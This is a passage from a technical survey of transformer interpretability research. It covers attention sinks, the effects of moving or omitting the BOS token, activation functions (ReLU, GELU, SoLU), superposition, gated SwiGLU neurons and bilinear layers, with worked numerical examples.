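Another option is to drop the requirement that the weights sum to one. Gu and colleagues replaced the softmax with a sigmoid, which turns each score into a weight between 0 and 1 regardless of the other scores. The sink rate fell from 18 to 0.4 per cent. When they divided the sigmoid weights by their sum, the rate rose to 30 per cent, so normalising the weights matters more than the exponential function. In models with 1 billion parameters, sigmoid attention reduced the sink rate from 45 to 2.5 per cent and removed the massive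 activations, but the loss was slightly higher (3.10 compared with 3.07).

Gated attention keeps the softmax but multiplies the attention output by a gate. Shangwen Sun and colleagues tested several versions of a design that Qiu and colleagues proposed in 2025. When each head or channel had its own gate, computed from the current stream vector, sinks disappeared and massive activations nearly disappeared, with little effect on perplexity. A single gate for all heads at a token did not remove the sinks, which makes sense if different heads need to be inactive at different times. Gates that were constant or depended only on the position or the token embedding also left strong sinks, probably because they cannot respond to whether the context contains anything relevant to a head.

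These designs could make attention maps easier to interpret, as Mingjie Sun and colleagues suggest, because a head would no longer put a large share of its attention on a sink token when nothing in the context is relevant to it. With gated attention, a researcher would also need to examine the gate, since it can reduce a head's output to almost nothing even when the head gives one token all its attention.

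### Why sinks may be useful

Barbero and colleagues propose that keeping heads inactive helps a model by limiting how much attention mixes information between tokens. Attention averages vectors from different tokens, and repeating this over many layers can make the vectors so similar that information is lost. They call this over-mixing and measure it by how strongly a small change to one token affects the final vectors of others.

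They prove an upper limit on this effect. The limit is a sum over all the paths through the layers from one token to another, and each path contributes the product of the attention weights along it. If every head gives half of its attention to the BOS token, the weights on the other tokens halve, and the contribution of a path with three attention steps falls to an eighth. The proof treats the attention weights as fixed, although changing a token would also change them.

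If the argument is right, sinks should be stronger in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. Among models with about 120 million parameters trained on the same total amount of data, sinks were almost absent in those trained on 128-token sequences and common in those trained on longer ones. The share of heads that put at least 80 per cent of their attention on the BOS token was 46 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B, 73 per cent in the 70B model and 78 per cent in the 405B model.

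The evidence is mixed on whether attention sinks become more common in larger models. Gu and colleagues compared five model families and found a clear increase with size only in Pythia. They counted a head as having a sink if more than 30 per cent of its attention went to the first token. By this standard, more than 90 per cent of heads in the Llama models they list have sinks, which leaves little room for an increase.

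Barbero and colleagues also changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and found that the change affected other tokens' vectors much more when they removed the BOS token. This fits the theory, but a model that always had a BOS token in training may behave abnormally without one, which could cause some of the difference.

Inactive heads may be useful because they limit over-mixing, but models with key biases, sigmoid attention or suitable gates can also limit it without using the first token as a sink. These models predict text about as well as models with sinks.

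### Moving, replacing or omitting the BOS token

A sink at the first position could depend on the position itself or on the BOS token that usually occupies it. To distinguish these possibilities, Ruscio and colleagues moved or replaced the BOS token. They measured the average attention that a position received from the head that attended to it most, on a scale from 0 to 1.

When researchers moved the BOS token to position 8, attention on that position was 0.92 in Llama 3.2 1B and 0.94 in Mistral 7B. They conclude that the sink follows the token, but in Llama, attention on position 0 was still 0.59, so position also matters. Replacing the BOS token with a random uncommon token reduced attention on position 0 to below 0.05 in Llama. For Mistral, they report only that it was below 0.40. The unaltered model scored 0.27, so this result does not show that the replacement reduced attention.

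The Llama result is hard to reconcile with two others. Shangwen Sun and colleagues put almost every vocabulary item at position 0 in seven Llama and Qwen models, and at least 98 per cent of them developed massive activations there. Gu and colleagues found sinks in 91 per cent of Llama 3 8B's heads on sequences of random tokens. The studies used models of different sizes and measured different things, which may explain part of the disagreement. Applying all three measurements to the same model would be a direct test.

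Qwen 2.5 3B adds no BOS token, yet position 0 still received the maximum of 1.00. In Llama and Mistral, the vector at position 0 is the same in every text that starts with BOS, while in Qwen it depends on the first token. In two of Qwen's sink heads, the identity of the first token explained 91 and 86 per cent of the variation in the main component of the head's output. A neuron that reads these heads could therefore respond to the first token of a text from far away. The effect on the neuron could still be small, because these percentages don't measure how large the variation is.

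When a text consists of one repeated token, attention sinks disappear in Llama and Mistral but remain in 62 per cent of GPT-2 XL's heads, because the models encode position differently. In the first two, which use RoPE, every position starts with the same vector, and averaging identical values gives the same result whatever the attention weights are. The positions therefore stay identical and all develop massive activations, so attention spreads over them. GPT-2's position embeddings give the first position a different starting vector from the others.

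The effect of omitting the BOS token depends on how the model was trained. Barbero and colleagues trained models with about 120 million parameters in several ways and tested each with and without BOS.

| Training arrangement | Sink rate with BOS | Sink rate without BOS | Loss with BOS | Loss without BOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-of-text markers only | 65% | 65% | 2.69 | 2.70 |
| BOS before each document, attention within documents only | 83% | 50% | 2.67 | 2.68 |
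| BOS always first in the sequence | 91% | 0% | 2.69 | 7.56 |
| BOS always first, attention otherwise within documents only | 91% | 0% | 2.67 | 7.78 |

In the first row, the end-of-text marker served as the BOS token during testing. In the third, omitting BOS raised perplexity from about 15 to about 1,900, so an interpretability experiment that omitted it would study a model that no longer works properly. In the second row, the loss hardly changes while many heads stop attending to the first token, which makes the problem easier to miss. A study should therefore use BOS the same way the model's training did and report whether its prompts began with it.

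### Effects on interpretability methods

A single sink can dominate statistics computed over all token positions. If the first token's vector is 14 times as long as each of the others, as Ruscio and colleagues measured in Llama and Mistral, its squared length is 196 times as large as theirs. That is 89 per cent of the total squared length in a 25-token prompt and 28 per cent in a 512-token text. In short prompts, averages of squared quantities, such as variance, therefore mostly reflect that one token.

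The same arithmetic applies to sparse autoencoders that minimise squared error. If an autoencoder reconstructs every vector with the same relative error, the first token of each 512-token text contributes 28 per cent of the loss, although its vector may be the same in every text. Leaving out the sink positions or rescaling all vectors to the same length avoids this.

A few very large coordinates can also dominate similarity measures. The two vectors in the normalisation example have a cosine similarity above 0.9999, although their last two coordinates have opposite signs. Mingjie Sun and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Timkey and van Schijndel, who found that a few coordinates with values up to 3,000 dominated several standard similarity measures in GPT-2. Computing the similarity between tokens with and without the largest coordinates shows how much those coordinates contribute to the score.

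The first position can seem irrelevant or essential depending on the intervention. If both prompts start with BOS, its vector is identical in the two runs, so patching it changes nothing. Setting the massive activations to zero can ruin the model's predictions, as it did in Llama 2 7B, even though their values hardly depend on the text. Replacing them with an average over all positions would also remove most of their magnitude. A researcher who wants to remove only text-specific information should use the average at that position across many prompts.

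Sinks also affect what an attention head contributes to a neuron. Suppose a head would add −0.5 to a neuron's pre-activation if it attended only to the BOS token. When no token matches, the head puts 0.9 of its attention on BOS, which contributes −0.45. When a token matches, BOS gets only 0.2 of the attention and contributes −0.1. This change alone raises the pre-activation by 0.35, apart from anything the head copies from the matching token. The neuron can therefore respond to the presence of a match, whichever token matched. A table of the tokens that excite the neuron through that head would miss this effect, but separating the BOS term from the rest of the head's output reveals it.

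## ReLU, GELU and SoLU neurons

The activation function is the last step in computing a neuron's output. The original transformer used ReLU, while BERT and GPT-2 used GELU (*Ghost in the Kernel*, 2026). Gated activations have since largely replaced both, according to *Prox* (2026). However, Nvidia's recent Nemotron-3 model family, whose architecture *Training nGPT* (2026) uses, still has a form of ReLU that squares positive pre-activations and sets negative ones to zero.

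### Values and slopes

For a pre-activation z, the two functions are

ReLU(z) = max(0, z),  GELU(z) = z · Φ(z)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. *Mathematical Introduction to Deep Learning* (2023) credits GELU to Hendrycks and Gimpel.

| Pre-activation | −3 | −2 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
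| GELU | −0.004 | −0.05 | −0.16 | −0.15 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 1.95 | 3.00 |

GELU reaches its lowest value, −0.17, at a pre-activation of about −0.75 and rises back towards zero as the pre-activation becomes more negative. Two quite different pre-activations can therefore give the same output, as −0.25 and −1.5 both give −0.10. A GELU neuron with a negative pre-activation also writes a small amount in the direction opposite to its output weights, whereas a ReLU neuron would write nothing.

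GELU's dip can cause attribution patching to estimate an effect with the wrong sign. In the earlier example of a ReLU neuron with a pre-activation of −1, the method missed the effect of an attention output that would have added 3 to the pre-activation. GELU has a slope of −0.083 at −1, so the method would predict that the activation falls by 0.25, but it actually rises by 2.11.

ReLU also makes a feed-forward layer easier to describe, because it multiplies each pre-activation by either 0 or 1. The active neurons therefore determine a linear map, which stays the same for nearby inputs that activate the same neurons. GELU multiplies each pre-activation z by Φ(z), which changes with every input. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) treats this multiplier as a constant, as RelP does, which gives a linear map that reproduces the layer's output for one input but only approximates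 it for nearby inputs.

### When a neuron counts as active

Suppose a neuron has pre-activations of −2, −0.5, 0.2, 0.6 and 1 on five tokens. With ReLU, it fires on three of them. With GELU, its outputs are −0.05, −0.15, 0.12, 0.44 and 0.84. It counts as active on all five tokens if the output only has to be non-zero, on three if it must be positive, and on one if it must exceed 0.5. Knittel and Pfister (2026) chose the 0.5 threshold for GPT-2 in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*.

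The choice of threshold matters most for dead neurons. If a ReLU neuron never fires on a collection of texts, its output is always zero, so removing it changes nothing on those texts. A GELU model has practically no neurons whose output is always zero. If "dead" instead means that the pre-activation is never positive, a dead GELU neuron's output can still vary between 0 and −0.17.

A single GELU neuron with a small negative activation has little effect, but a layer has thousands of neurons. GPT-2 Small has 3,072 per layer. If each had an activation of −0.1, and their output weight vectors had equal lengths and unrelated directions, their combined output would be about 5.5 times as long as one neuron's output weight vector. Much of this output might be the same for every token and act as a bias. Replacing weak GELU activations with their averages is therefore safer than replacing them with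 zeros.

The sign of the pre-activation means the same thing in both kinds of model, so it is the simplest basis for comparing them. However, it describes the neuron's input and doesn't show how large its output is.

### Dead neurons and token detectors in OPT

Because OPT uses ReLU, Voita and colleagues could record whether a neuron fired without choosing a threshold. In some layers of the 66B model, over 70 per cent of neurons were "dead", meaning they never fired on more than 20 million tokens of varied text. Dead neurons occurred only in the first half of the network, and the remaining neurons fired least often in the layers with the most dead neurons. Larger models had more dead neurons, and the post-norm 350M model had none.

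They suggest that early layers mostly represent simple patterns, such as particular words, which are few enough to have their own neurons. Later layers represent more concepts than they have neurons, so every neuron is in use. Some of the dead neurons may respond only to rare inputs. For example, a phrase that occurs once in 100 million tokens will probably not appear in a sample of 20 million.

ReLU may cause some of the dead neurons. A ReLU neuron whose pre-activation is negative on every training text receives no gradient, so gradient updates to its own weights cannot revive it. GELU generally has a nonzero slope for negative inputs, so such a neuron can recover. But this difference would apply to every layer, so it does not explain why the second half of OPT has no dead neurons.

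Many of the live neurons in the first half respond to specific tokens. Voita and colleagues classed a neuron as a token detector if it passed three tests:

1. Between one and five tokens account for at least 95 per cent of the neuron's activations.
2. Among these, the neuron fires at least 95 per cent of the time that the token occurs. Tokens that fail this test do not count as detected.
3. The detected tokens together account for at least 95 per cent of the activations.

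The analysis excluded the BOS token, which caused most of the activations of many neurons. The 66B model had 5,351 token detectors, only about 0.2 per cent of its 2.4 million feed-forward neurons, but the tests are strict and the count leaves out neurons that detect phrases of two or three tokens. Most detectors respond to variants of one word, such as "school", "School" and "schooling". No layer detects more than about 1,500 tokens, but the model detects over 10,000 in total because each layer covers mostly different tokens from the layers before it.

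Voita and colleagues projected the detectors' output weights onto the vocabulary and looked at the highest and lowest scores to see which tokens each detector promotes and suppresses. The neuron that detects "school" raises the scores of "girl", "boy" and "district" and lowers those of "school" and its variants. More than 80 per cent of token detectors lower the scores of the tokens that trigger them, compared with the roughly half expected if the directions were random.

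These neurons seem to remove the current token's identity from the residual stream, whereas researchers had assumed that later additions to the stream only obscure it. The projection shows the direction of each neuron's output, but not how much of the token's identity the neuron removes or whether predictions depend on the removal.

The interpretation also relies on OPT using the same matrix to embed tokens and to compute logits, so that lowering a token's score also subtracts part of its embedding from the residual stream. Pythia, which has GELU neurons, uses two separate matrices. A neuron there could lower the current token's score without removing its embedding, so a researcher would have to check both effects.

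Voita and colleagues studied token detectors only in models with ReLU, and their criteria need changing before anyone can apply them to GELU. If any non-zero output counts as firing, every GELU neuron fires on practically every token, so none can be a token detector. With a high threshold, a neuron might pass because it responds strongly to "school", although it also responds weakly to many other words. The finding that detectors suppress their trigger tokens would be easier to check, because it requires only the weights once the detectors are known. However, a GELU detector would weakly promote its trigger whenever its pre-activation was negative.

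### How the activation function affects superposition

Token detectors, neurons that each respond to one word, are the simplest to interpret. Superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions, makes most neurons harder to interpret. The activation function can both enable and limit superposition.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues compared two small networks that compress a list of features x into a shorter vector Wx and then reconstruct it:

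linear: x′ = WᵀWx + b,  ReLU: x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The linear network never benefits from storing more features than it has dimensions, because interference between features increases the loss by more than representing the extra features reduces it. ReLU can remove some of the interference. Suppose the network stores two features in one dimension, with W = (1, −1) and b = 0. If only the first feature is present, x is (1, 0) and WᵀWx is (1, −1). ReLU sets the −1 to zero, so the output matches x. If both features are present, they cancel and the network loses both. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together.

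GELU filters less cleanly. In the same example, it returns (0.84, −0.16). Larger weights can restore the first value to 1, but the second still has an error of about −0.14.

An activation function in the hidden layer gives the network a privileged basis. To test whether features align with this basis, Elhage and colleagues trained networks to compute absolute values, which ReLU neurons can do because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). With three features and six neurons, each feature had two neurons, one for positive values and one for negative values. With 100 features and 40 neurons, each neuron represented one feature when features were common, but neurons represented more than one when features were rare.

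Between these extremes, many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. Their strongest activations came almost entirely from the main feature, while their weaker activations came from a mixture of features. Shabalin and Piotrowski found the same pattern in language models.

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) compares quadratic, ReLU and GELU activation functions in two toy models, the reconstruction model above and one that computes a nonlinear function of its features. The paper measures each feature's capacity, the fraction of a dimension that the model uses to represent it. With all three functions, common features received either a whole dimension or none, while rarer ones could share. For the quadratic function, the paper proves that features share dimensions only if their kurtosis is above 3, the value for a normal distribution. Kurtosis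 is high when a feature is usually close to zero and occasionally large.

The task also affected how the models represented features. In the reconstruction model, many features received almost exactly half a dimension, which suggests that they formed opposite pairs as in the example above. In the other model, capacity varied smoothly, and each shared feature spread over many neurons.

A student project, *The Effect of Activation Functions On Superposition in Toy Models*, reports a larger difference between ReLU and GELU. It changed only the activation function at the output of the reconstruction model. When features were absent more than 90 per cent of the time, they almost always shared dimensions in ReLU networks, but GELU networks often still gave a feature its own dimension. This is weak evidence because the networks compressed only two features into one dimension or ten into five.

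The loss function can matter too. *Alternative models of superposition*, a short and explicitly tentative blog post, reports that a network can fit dozens of features into two dimensions when the loss counts only the errors on active features. Because so many factors affect the result, toy models cannot predict how replacing ReLU with GELU would change a language model's neurons.

### SoLU, an activation function designed for interpretability

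Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to reduce superposition in full-sized language models by changing the activation function. They started from the approximation GELU(z) ≈ z · sigmoid(1.7z) and replaced the sigmoid with a softmax over the neurons in the layer:

SoLU(z)ᵢ = zᵢ · exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

With SoLU, large pre-activations suppress small ones. For example, (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes about (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02). SoLU also penalises features spread over several neurons. The vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) both have length 4, but SoLU turns them into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which have lengths 3.8 and 1. A model should therefore learn to put a feature on one neuron when the feature needs to have a strong effect.

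SoLU alone made neurons seem much easier to interpret, but models using it performed only as well as ordinary models 30 to 50 per cent smaller. With a LayerNorm added after SoLU, models from 10 million to 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size.

To measure interpretability, some of the researchers rated 60 neurons from each model without knowing which model a neuron came from. For each neuron, they had one or two minutes to read roughly 20 text excerpts that activated it strongly. A neuron counted as interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80 per cent of its strongest activations.

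| Model | Ordinary | SoLU with LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers (four models of each kind) | About 35% | About 60% |
| 64 layers | 33% | 42% |

The improvement in the smaller models is too large to be chance, but with 60 neurons per model, the 9-point difference at 64 layers is about the size of the sampling error. Elhage and colleagues suggest that larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which take longer than two minutes to recognise. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU scored about halfway between the other two 16-layer models, so SoLU does not account for all the improvement.

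The SoLU models helped the researchers understand early layers, where they had previously made little progress. They found separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. Some late neurons helped spell out words. One fired on "st" and raised the score of "rag", as in "stragglers". In a one-layer model, a neuron fired on base64, an encoding that looks like random letters. Its output weights raised the scores of similar strings, which confirmed what the text examples suggested.

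The extra LayerNorm probably undoes part of SoLU's effect. LayerNorm removes differences in overall size, so it turns both (2, 0, 2, 0) and (0.2, 0, 0.2, 0) into (1, −1, 1, −1) before gains and biases are applied. If SoLU shrinks a feature because it is spread over many neurons, LayerNorm can enlarge it again before the layer writes to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues suspect that models use this to keep features in superposition, at least when no feature with its own neuron is active.

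They checked this on a neuron that responded to "left" and "right", especially for parts of the body. One author sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted this description. Among weak activations, far more examples failed to fit after LayerNorm than before it. The check covered only one neuron and was not blinded, but the result matched their impression of other neurons. Someone who looked only at the activations before LayerNorm would miss these features and could wrongly conclude that they fully understood the layer.

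The researchers later lost confidence in their rating method, because a neuron's strongest activations are a poor guide to its weaker ones. SoLU favors neurons whose strongest activations have one clear meaning, whatever their weaker ones represent. The ratings therefore show that an activation function can make strong activations easier to interpret with almost no loss in performance, but not that SoLU reduces superposition overall.

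### Sparse dependencies between neurons

Even if a neuron responds to several features, it might depend on only a few earlier components. Knittel and Pfister tested this in GPT-2, from Small to XL, and in Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has gated neurons. They split each pre-activation into contributions from the embeddings, earlier neurons and single dimensions of the attention output. If a component has activation c and output weights u, and the target neuron has reading weights w, its relevance is

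relevance = (w · u)² × variance of c/σ

Here σ is the normalisation scale. A component ranks highly if its output aligns with the neuron's input weights and its activation varies a lot between tokens. For each neuron, Knittel and Pfister kept the embeddings and the most relevant components, and replaced the others with their averages.

They then used the altered pre-activation to predict whether the neuron's real activation exceeded 0.5. They measured accuracy with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen active case scores higher than a randomly chosen inactive one, so guessing gives 0.5. Keeping 5 per cent of the components gave an AUROC above 0.9 in most layers. In the middle layers, keeping a random 25 per cent gave only 0.7 to 0.86.

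A neuron in the seventh layer of GPT-2 Small has about 24,000 earlier components, so even 5 per cent of them is about 1,200. Fewer matter on any one token, because most neurons are only weakly active at a given time. When Knittel and Pfister also replaced all but the top 5 per cent of activations in each earlier layer with an average inactive value, the results for the middle layer hardly changed. This is some evidence that GPT-2 is sparse in practice, even though its GELU neurons almost never output exactly zero.

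Small errors in each neuron could still add up, so they also applied the restrictions in every layer at once. They compared their method with a simpler one that kept the components whose activations varied most, regardless of the target neuron. The table gives the share of components at which choosing them separately for each neuron was no longer clearly better than the simpler method.

| Model | Share of components kept |
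|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small and Medium | Between 5% and 10% |
| GPT-2 Large and XL | About 15% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Between 15% and 25% |

Above these levels, perplexity stayed close to the intact model's. Qwen's higher figure does not show that gated neurons depend on more components, because Qwen differs from GPT-2 in many other ways and the test restricted both readings that a gated neuron multiplies.

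In the tests on single neurons, Knittel and Pfister held the normalisation scale at its real value, so a component could count as irrelevant even if it affected the neuron through the scale. The counts for attention, unlike those for neurons, also depend on an arbitrary choice of axes. Rotating a head's value vectors and adjusting W_O to match leaves the head's output unchanged but changes how many of its dimensions seem relevant.

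### Comparisons that change only the activation function

Most studies that change only the activation function measure performance rather than how easy the neurons are to interpret. For example, *Masked Gated Linear Unit* (2025) compares ReLU, GELU and SiLU in a type of gated layer and finds that ReLU performs slightly worse. *Training nGPT* compares squared ReLU with SwiGLU in models with up to 30 billion parameters and reports that SwiGLU trained up to 5 per cent more slowly.

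*Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) compares the internal mechanisms of small transformers with GELU or SiLU in their gated layers. It trained five copies of each on three tasks and repeated its main analyses with SiLU. On modular addition, where small networks often represent numbers as waves, it measured how strongly each neuron concentrated on particular frequencies. The score was 0.17 with both functions. Accuracy was also similar, except that one of the five SiLU models without experts failed to learn the addition task.

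We can infer little about ReLU from this agreement, because GELU and SiLU are both smooth curves that dip below zero and don't produce the exact zeros that the OPT results depend on. A more informative test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with ReLU and one with GELU, count a neuron as firing when its pre-activation is positive, and compare how many dead neurons and token detectors each model has.

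## Gated neurons: SwiGLU, GeGLU and bilinear layers

In a gated feed-forward layer, each neuron reads the residual stream along two directions and multiplies the results. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) credits Yann Dauphin and colleagues with introducing gated linear units in 2017. In 2020, Noam Shazeer tried several versions in transformers, including SwiGLU and GeGLU, and found that they consistently outperformed ungated layers. According to *Prox*, SwiGLU is still the most widely adopted version. Researchers studying current models therefore usually deal with neurons that have two reading directions instead of one.

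### Activations of both signs

A gated neuron has gate weights w_gate, input weights w_in and output weights u. If x̂ is the normalised stream vector, the neuron computes

g = w_gate · x̂,  h = w_in · x̂,  activation = Swish(g) · h

and adds its activation times u to the stream. Swish, also known as SiLU, is the function Swish(z) = z · sigmoid(z), where the sigmoid rises from 0 to 1 as z increases. Swish is close to z for large positive inputs and close to zero for large negative ones. In between it dips below zero, to −0.28 at an input of about −1.3. GeGLU is the same except that GELU takes the place of Swish.

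The sign of the activation depends on both readings:

| Gate reading g | Input reading h | Swish(g) | Activation | What the neuron writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.76 | 5.3 | A large multiple of u |
| 2 | −3 | 1.76 | −5.3 | A large multiple of −u |
| −2 | −3 | −0.24 | 0.7 | A small multiple of u |
| −2 | 3 | −0.24 | −0.7 | A small multiple of −u |

One gated neuron can therefore write strongly in two opposite directions. If u raises the score of "hot" and lowers that of "cold", the neuron promotes "hot" in the first row and "cold" in the second. A ReLU neuron can write only in the direction of its output weights, and a GELU neuron can write in the opposite direction only weakly.

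This affects the common practice of labelling a neuron by the texts that activate it most. A list of the highest activations leaves out the second row, and a list of the largest absolute values mixes it with the first, so a researcher needs separate lists for positive and negative activations. Recording the sign of the gate also helps, because a weak positive activation can mean that both readings were positive or that both were negative. For strong activations the gate is almost always positive, because with a negative gate the input reading would have to be about −19 to produce an activation of 5.3.

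The sign of a gated neuron's activation is a convention. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that reversing the signs of both w_in and u leaves the neuron's effect unchanged. Reversing the sign of the gate weights does change the effect, because Swish treats positive and negative inputs differently.

When the gate reading is large and positive, Swish(g) is close to g, and the activation is approximately

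gh = ((g + h)² − (g − h)²) / 4

Shabalin and Piotrowski use this approximation to give each sign of a neuron's activation its own reading direction. A strong positive activation needs a large value of (w_in + w_gate) · x̂, and a strong negative one needs a large negative value of (w_in − w_gate) · x̂. They therefore counted each neuron as two features when they compared neurons with transcoders. The dot product of the two directions is |w_in|² − |w_gate|², so whether they are nearly at right angles depends on whether w_in and w_gate have similar lengths. Shabalin and Piotrowski instead state that the directions are nearly at right angles because w_in and w_gate are.

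### Six classes of neuron

Gerstner and Schütze classify neurons by comparing their output weights u with their input weights w_in and w_gate. They use the cosine between w_in and u and the absolute value of the cosine between w_gate and u, because the symmetry above makes the second cosine's sign arbitrary. They treat a cosine as clearly nonzero if its absolute value is above 0.5.

| Class | Cosine of w_in and u | Size of cosine of w_gate and u | Effect when the gate reading is positive |
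|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Above 0.5 | Above 0.5 | Adds more of the direction it detects |
| Conditional enrichment | Above 0.5 | Below 0.5 | Strengthens what is already present along w_in, if the gate's separate condition holds |
| Depletion | Below −0.5 | Above 0.5 | Removes some of the direction it detects |
| Conditional depletion | Below −0.5 | Below 0.5 | Weakens what is present along w_in, if the gate's separate condition holds |
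| Proportional change | Near zero | Above 0.5 | Writes along the gate direction, in proportion to the input reading |
| Orthogonal output | Near zero | Below 0.5 | Writes a direction that it does not read |

For example, suppose a neuron's gate responds when the next word is likely to be a verb, and w_in and u both point along the direction for "review". When a verb is likely, this conditional enrichment neuron makes "review" more likely if it is already a candidate, and adds to the evidence against "review" if the stream already contains such evidence. When a verb is unlikely, the neuron does little.

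Gerstner and Schütze applied the scheme to 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. In Llama 3.2 3B, 25 per cent of neurons belonged to one of the first five classes, and the share reached about 50 per cent in layers 7 to 11. More than 80 per cent of these neurons were conditional enrichment neurons. In late layers, the neurons that wrote to a direction they read were often depletion or proportional change neurons. In the other models too, the median cosine between w_in and u was positive in the early and middle layers and negative at the end. Some also had many conditional depletion neurons in the later middle layers. The first layer varied most between models.

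The number of neurons in each class depends on the 0.5 cosine threshold, which is far above chance. In 3,000 dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors is typically about 0.02. Many neurons in the orthogonal output class had cosines well away from zero, and the neurons did not cluster around zero. The change in the median from layer to layer is therefore more reliable than the count in any class.

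Gerstner and Schütze suggest that enrichment neurons add related information, such as "Dublin" when the stream represents Ireland, and that depletion neurons remove attributes that the next token does not need. They did not disable any neurons to test this.

### How well weights predict behaviour

Gerstner and Schütze compared weights with behaviour by examining one neuron of each class in OLMo-7B on 20 million tokens of the model's training data. The enrichment neuron behaved as its weights suggest, promoting "review" where that was already a likely continuation, for instance after the description of an e-book. The proportional change neuron promoted "when", but only through its negative activations.

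The depletion neuron was harder to predict. Its input weights point towards "again", its gate weights point roughly away from it, and a negative activation promotes "again". On tokens such as "once", where "again" could plausibly come next, the neuron had a weak negative activation and made "again" more likely, which is the opposite of depletion.

A simplified version of this neuron explains the result. Let all three weight vectors lie along one line, and let z be the amount of "again" in the stream. The input reading is then z, the gate reading is −z, and the activation is

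Swish(−z) · z = −z² · sigmoid(−z)

This is never positive, so the neuron always writes towards "again". At z = −2 the activation is −3.5, which strongly counteracts the evidence against "again". At z = 1 it is −0.27, which slightly reinforces "again". The neuron therefore depletes when z is negative and enriches when z is positive, but its class name describes only what it does when the gate reading is positive.

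The simplified neuron never has a positive activation, but the real one often does, mostly on punctuation before words such as "meanwhile" and "instead". Gerstner and Schütze found this surprising because the cosine between the gate and input weights is −0.72. But even for inputs in random directions, the dot products with two such weight vectors have the same sign about a quarter of the time.

A small cosine can also be misleading, because a neuron's gate and input weights can be orthogonal and still both respond to the same concept. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal, but each has a cosine of 0.71 with (1, 1). In their conditional enrichment neuron for "well", the gate is a second test for "well", although the class name implies that it is a separate condition. Double checking makes a neuron more selective. In the two-dimensional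 example, both readings are positive in only a quarter of the plane, while a single reading is positive in half of it.

The weights therefore show how a neuron's output depends on its two readings, but not which combinations of readings occur in real text. The six neurons are also a favourable sample, because Gerstner and Schütze chose them for their clear effects on particular tokens and all of them come from the last layers.

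Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) ran a broader test in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*. They took 100 random neurons from each of two layers in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. For each neuron they searched near the gate weights for directions that score a few tokens very highly and most others near zero. A language model described each direction and then wrote 40 texts that matched the description and 40 that did not. A direction passed if the matching texts activated the neuron significantly more.

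| Source of the directions | Llama, layer 18 | Llama, layer 22 | Gemma, layer 4 | Gemma, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron weights | 71% | 58% | 46% | 47% |
| Best sparse autoencoder method | 49% | 46% | 34% | 37% |
| Random baseline | 25% | 20% | 17% | 24% |

Directions from the weights beat both alternatives, although about half of them failed in Gemma. The descriptions relied on more than the weights, because the language model was also given texts that matched each direction. On the input side, the test used only the gate weights, but when the gate is positive, the input reading determines whether the neuron writes u or −u.

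### Bilinear layers

A bilinear layer drops Swish, so each neuron's activation is gh. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) attributes the idea of using such layers for interpretability to Lee Sharkey, who pointed out in 2023 that linear algebra can describe them completely. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) develop this idea in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*.

The method starts from a direction d in the layer's output, such as the direction that raises the score of one token. Let neuron n have reading weights pₙ and qₙ and output weights uₙ. Its contribution along d is (d · uₙ)(pₙ · x)(qₙ · x). Adding up all the neurons gives

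d · output = xᵀQx,  where Q = Σₙ (d · uₙ) pₙqₙᵀ

The matrix Q contains the effect of every pair of input coordinates on the chosen output. Since x appears on both sides, averaging Q with its transpose does not change the result and makes the matrix symmetric. A symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues λₖ and perpendicular eigenvectors eₖ, so

d · output = Σₖ λₖ (eₖ · x)²

Each term now depends on a single input direction. Terms with positive eigenvalues push the output towards d, and terms with negative eigenvalues push it away. Because of the square, x and −x have the same effect.

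As an example, take one neuron with p = (1, 0), q = (0, 1) and d · u = 1, which outputs x₁x₂. The eigenvectors point along (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues ½ and −½, and the formula becomes

x₁x₂ = ((x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²) / 4

These are the sum and difference directions that Shabalin and Piotrowski use for SwiGLU neurons. The input (2, 3) gives (25 − 1)/4 = 6. The input (2, 0) gives (4 − 4)/4 = 0, because the two terms cancel when only one reading is active.

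Pearce and colleagues first tested the method on small networks that recognise handwritten digits. For each digit, only a few of the 512 eigenvalues were large, and the top eigenvectors looked like parts of the digit. For a 5, two of them detected the horizontal stroke at the top in slightly different positions. Keeping only a few eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01 per cent, and separate training runs produced similar top eigenvectors (cosine similarity 0.8 to 0.9). Networks trained without added noise had eigenvectors concentrated on stray pixels near the edge of the image, a sign of overfitting visible from the weights alone.

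They also trained a bilinear network on a task from a public interpretability challenge. The challenge's original network had learned to classify images by whether they resembled a secret target image or its negative, and earlier researchers had needed several methods and a hint to discover this. In the bilinear network, one eigenvector had a large eigenvalue and showed the target. The task suits the method unusually well, since a squared term treats a pattern and its negative alike.

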